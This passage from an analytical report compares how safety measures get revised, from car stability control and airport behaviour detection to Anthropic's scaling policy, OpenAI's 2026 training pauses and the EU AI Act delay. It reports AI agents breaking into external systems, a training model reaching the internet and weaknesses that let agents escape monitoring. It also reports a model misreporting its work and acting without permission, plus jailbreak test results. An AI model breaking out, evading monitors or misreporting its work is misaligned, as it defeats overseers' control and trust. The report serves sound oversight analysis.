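| How long did it take? | About 9 years from the first cars to the rule | About 10 years from the shared programme to its end | About 14 years from the first tests to the programme's end |

The speed of each decision also depended on who needed evidence to act. NHTSA had to justify a rule that would impose costs on manufacturers, so it gathered the evidence first. The TSA had already hired thousands of officers by the time anyone asked for proof, and its critics needed seven years after the 2010 audit to get the programme closed. A 2003 pilot measuring how well officers identified people with something to hide could have raised the same doubts before the agency spent $900 million.

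### Which AI measures are similar

A filter against common fraud is the AI safeguard most like stability control, because the harm happens often and a developer can introduce the filter gradually. The developer can also choose the first users at random, which NHTSA couldn't do with car buyers. But fraudsters adapt to the filter. The evidence is also less independent, because the developer holds most of the data on misuse, whereas the police record crashes.

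AI developers often introduce a safeguard together with a new model, much as carmakers introduced stability control with rollover curtains. NHTSA could exclude those vehicles and still have dozens of models to compare. An AI developer may release only a few models a year, so excluding any could leave too few to compare. The developer could instead add the safeguard to the old model a few weeks before releasing the new one, so that evaluators can measure the safeguard's effect separately.

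Laws that require developers to file test results resemble the clozapine programme. The tests may prevent harm, while the filing mostly ensures that developers run them. If every developer routinely tested its models thoroughly, a government could consider ending the duty to file, but it would need another way to check whether the testing continued. The FDA can consult hospital and insurance records, which are kept for other reasons, but there is no comparable source for what happens inside an AI company.

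NHTSA's way of crediting its rule would also suit AI laws. If seven of ten developers have a safeguard before a law requires it, at most three adopt it because of the law. Those three may matter disproportionately, though, because attackers will go to the developers with the weakest protection. Cars are different because each new stability control system protects roughly the people in that vehicle, and crashes don't shift to cars without one.

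Safeguards against rare catastrophic misuse and monitors that search a model's reasoning for hidden bad intentions are closer to behaviour detection at airports. A monitor can flag thousands of harmless conversations and catch some minor misbehaviour without showing whether it would catch a serious plot. Investigators who review its alerts should therefore also review a random sample of other conversations, without knowing which were flagged, and apply the same standard to both.

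AI developers have a major advantage over the TSA because they can train a model to secretly pursue a harmful aim, give it thousands of tasks, and count how often the monitor detects it. A model trained to deceive may behave differently from one that learned to deceive unprompted, just as someone playing an attacker differs from a real one. Even so, a monitor that misses most of the planted cases has failed a fair test, and the developer can find this out before relying on it.

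## How AI companies and governments have revised their measures

AI companies and governments have revised their measures much faster than the American agencies in the previous section did. OpenAI stopped and restarted parts of its training twice between July and October 2026. The European Union postponed some of the main duties in its AI Act before they applied to anyone.

A revision is hard to judge from the new text alone. A company that drops a safeguard may have found that it prevents nothing, or may simply want to launch sooner. It helps to ask what prompted the change, whether anyone had stated a criterion beforehand, who decided, and whether they published their evidence.

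### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. It pledged to pause if it couldn't build those safeguards in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause.

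Anthropic (2026) explained the change by comparing the old policy's results with its "theory of change", the chain of results the company had expected in 2023. Few developers have done this in public. Some of the expected results had occurred. The policy had pushed staff to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic switched these filters on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. These are changes in companies' behaviour, though, and Anthropic can't know how many would have happened anyway.

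Other steps in Anthropic's plan had failed. The company had hoped that other companies and governments would act when they learned that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

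Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the policy's later requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". It argued that if it stopped while its competitors carried on, less careful companies would take the lead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real.

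In the terms used earlier, Anthropic had found a theory failure, because thresholds did not produce the agreement it expected. Redesigning the policy was a reasonable response. But the failure concerned the policy's influence on others. It was not evidence about whether pausing would have kept Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model, which was the more direct purpose of the pledge. Anthropic's reasons for changing that part of the pledge were feasibility and competition. Every developer can make the same competitive argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them will ever pause.

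### How firm the pledge was

Anthropic's old policy set conditions for weakening it. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was unconditional.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get that impression. One critic, commenting on the piece, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. This is one person's recollection, but it helps to explain why Anthropic lost trust over the revision even though the footnote allowed something similar.

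Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later came to accept it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather Anthropic openly back away from its commitment than make a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had invoked its escape clause instead, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little to the danger, whether or not they did. Williams and Freund still see a loss, because a pause would have been a costly, visible signal that Anthropic considered the risk serious, and a report saying so will not get the same attention.

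They also fear that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without explaining why. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies were weakening theirs without clear justification.

### Thresholds that move when a model gets close

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also covers AI systems that do AI research. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case showing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals.

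On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had previously used this definition for the next level up. Anthropic no longer commits to writing the case, although it now asks the whole industry to produce a similar "strong argument".

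Anthropic may have had good reasons for this change. A threshold that nobody can measure is a poor trigger, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the policy didn't require one. But a rule written in advance is supposed to stop a company from raising a threshold just as its models approach it. An outsider can't tell from the timing whether the change was a correction or a retreat, and would need to know whether Anthropic would have made it with its models still far below the threshold.

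Smaller revisions have the same ambiguity. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, then extended the deadline to six months. It reported the lapse itself and explained that rushed tests can miss what a model is able to do. But if a model can cross a threshold at any point between tests, doubling the interval also doubles the average time before anyone notices, from six weeks to three months. In May 2025, the month it switched on its stricter safeguards, Anthropic also narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor revision.

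Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw a related flaw in its old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Lighter consequences weaken that incentive, but having someone outside the company judge whether a model has crossed the threshold would also weaken it.

### What Anthropic promises now

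Version 3.0 keeps the existing safeguards. It adds a Risk Report every three to six months, which must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company is going ahead. It also adds a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but isn't bound to meet.

One goal on a list Anthropic published was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. In early April, five weeks after publishing the list, Anthropic announced that it had launched the projects, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones for them. That was the right next step, because launching a project doesn't by itself make anything more secure.

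The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. But since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. The company also clarified that month that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, and the clarification contains no commitment that outsiders could check.

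### OpenAI's first pause

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let workloads resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

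On 7 August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's safety framework had already defined that level, which a model can reach, for example, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This is the clearest case here of a company following a rule it had written in advance. OpenAI acted while the evidence was uncertain and confirmed only later that Astra met the definition.

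The pause after the break-in had a much vaguer basis. OpenAI says it was carrying out a commitment to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such a commitment, because only the company decides which risks are unacceptable.

The conditions for restarting were vague too. OpenAI wanted to test its safeguards on smaller training runs and gather more evidence of alignment (that its models act as intended), but it did not say how much would be enough. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Outsiders know that OpenAI judged its own requirements met, but they know little about how demanding those requirements were.

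If OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### The evidence behind the restart

A few days after the restart, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement. By the arithmetic used earlier, someone who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting past the model's own refusals at least once, though OpenAI has further filters behind those refusals.

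The company also built a test from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the break-in, and added tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without the safeguards that protect public use, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. If there were 100 independent tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Turning an incident into a test is good practice, but a model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut and still take others. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both results can be true, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, but they suggest that a developer's own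 tests are a weak basis for a general claim about a model's behaviour.

### The September pause

On 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, a research model in training got limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours after that. If the August rule applied to this kind of alert, staff should have stopped the run about two hours sooner. The monitoring system worked, but the people or procedures for responding to it were too slow, which is an implementation failure.

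OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days. The pause ended on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting them.

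That is a better basis for restarting than the one given in August, because the company tested the safeguard that had failed and described the results. But its careful wording doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, and the next model may manage those easily.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, announced on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

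By November OpenAI had gone further and adopted a policy of training its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the policy as a response to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. The company could loosen the policy if those improve, and it would help to state now what improvements would justify that.

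### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. The new model was not the one involved in the 20 September incident. In internal tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

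OpenAI gave up a launch in response to evidence about the model's behaviour. The company evidently had a minimum standard, but Jain publicly described only the areas in which the model fell short, not its scores or the level required. Outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell, or whether OpenAI would hold a later model to the same standard if a competitor were ahead.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for pulling Astra 6.1. Sam Altman, its chief executive, treated the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the decision and noted that less than a month had passed since the previous release. An assistant that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a risk, so this case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that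 customers loved.

### Safety cases as a condition for training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, the structured argument described earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

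The guidelines contain much of what a decision rule needs. Bu Shuqing summarises them for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team has written its case, another employee looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, which would help with delays like the one on 20 September. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case.

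Giving each reviewer a veto makes approval harder, and the more independent the reviewers are, the harder it becomes. Suppose each of three reviewers would spot a serious flaw 60% of the time. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 94% if they judge independently, but only 60% if they all rely on the same test results and would miss the same flaws. OpenAI's reviewers all work for a company that wants to launch, and the dissenting report is meant to offset that.

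The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover training but not what happens once staff or customers use a model. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doubts that more rules will be enough. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he resigned, writing that the company's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. If he is right, the dissenting reports will be written in a hurry too. How often a case leads to a delay is one sign of whether the reviews work, since a review that never stops anything may have little effect.

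On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to assess its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people there for four months, and will check, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for undermining their safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

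### The EU's postponed duties

The EU wrote reviews into its AI Act from the start. Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses need changing, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The law's strictest duties for companies apply to high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Those duties were due to start in August 2026.

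In July 2026 an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards for complying with the duties were late, and because of the cost to business. The duties had not yet applied, so there was no evidence of their effect to consider. The Commission supported its proposal with a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment.

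The argument about standards is strong. A company that must comply before the standards exist has to guess what they will require, and may have to rebuild its systems when they appear. Officials would also struggle to enforce duties that nobody has defined. This resembles the case for the "sunrise clauses" described earlier, which delay a law until an agency can enforce it.

But people rejected by faulty software will go without the protection for another 16 months. Companies that prepared on time have spent money that their slower competitors saved, and next time they may wait too. An impact assessment could have weighed these drawbacks against the savings and considered narrower options, such as delaying only the duties that depend on the standards. Without one, it is hard to judge whether the delay was the right length.

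The postponement also weakens the review. The Commission would have had three years of experience with the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring before its 2029 report. It will now have 20 months, and only 12 for regulated products. The report may come too early to find any effect, since the first months of a new law mostly bring confusion and late paperwork. The EU could postpone the report too, or it could start collecting data on wrongful rejections now to give evaluators a baseline from before the duties apply.

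The United States likewise abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before seeing any results.

### Comparing the revisions

| Revision | Signal | Criterion stated beforehand? | Who decided | Evidence published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Unclear test results, little government action, competition | Partly, in an escape clause it didn't use | Anthropic | Its reasons, but no data on what a pause would do |
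| OpenAI slows Astra | Tests of hacking ability | Yes | OpenAI | Yes, in part |
| OpenAI pauses after the July break-in | An incident | Only in general terms | OpenAI | An incident report and some test results |
| OpenAI pauses in September | An incident | No specific threshold for restarting | OpenAI | A description of its tests, with fixes that METR and Redwood had not verified |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of honesty and obedience | A bar exists, but its level isn't public | OpenAI | A description, without scores |
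| The EU postpones high-risk duties | Late standards, cost | No | EU lawmakers | A staff working document |

OpenAI's decisions rested mostly on evidence that a model was dangerous or that a safeguard had failed. The EU acted because of cost and readiness, and Anthropic for mixed reasons. None of the organizations in the table could point to evidence of how much harm its measure had prevented. Evidence led mainly to tighter measures. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after incidents and bad test results, whereas Anthropic and the EU loosened commitments without finding that they were unnecessary. By contrast, the FDA had 20 years of data on the risk when it dropped its reporting rule for clozapine.

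Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations after the break-ins described earlier, and later resumed them. Whether it was right to resume depends on what conditions it set itself first and who checked that it met them. It also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. This looks like a reaction to the same events, but Anthropic says it decided this independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

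### Proposals for shared thresholds

Anthropic gave up its pledge partly because competitors had not made the same one. OpenAI similarly complains that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. At the start of December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide thresholds. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before one of its models crossed a threshold.

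They want to base the thresholds on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely continuations, so a lower value means a better model. For the first threshold, the safeguards would focus on whether the developer can still monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI finds harder as models improve. In the terms used earlier, perplexity would be the key risk indicator and monitoring the key control indicator.

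Developers can easily calculate perplexity for every model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Laws based on training compute also fail to account for these improvements. OpenAI has published its own models' values over time, but it calculated them on its internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

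The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have. A company close to a threshold would have the same reason Anthropic had under its old policy to interpret the number in its own favor, and its interpretation would now apply to its competitors as well.
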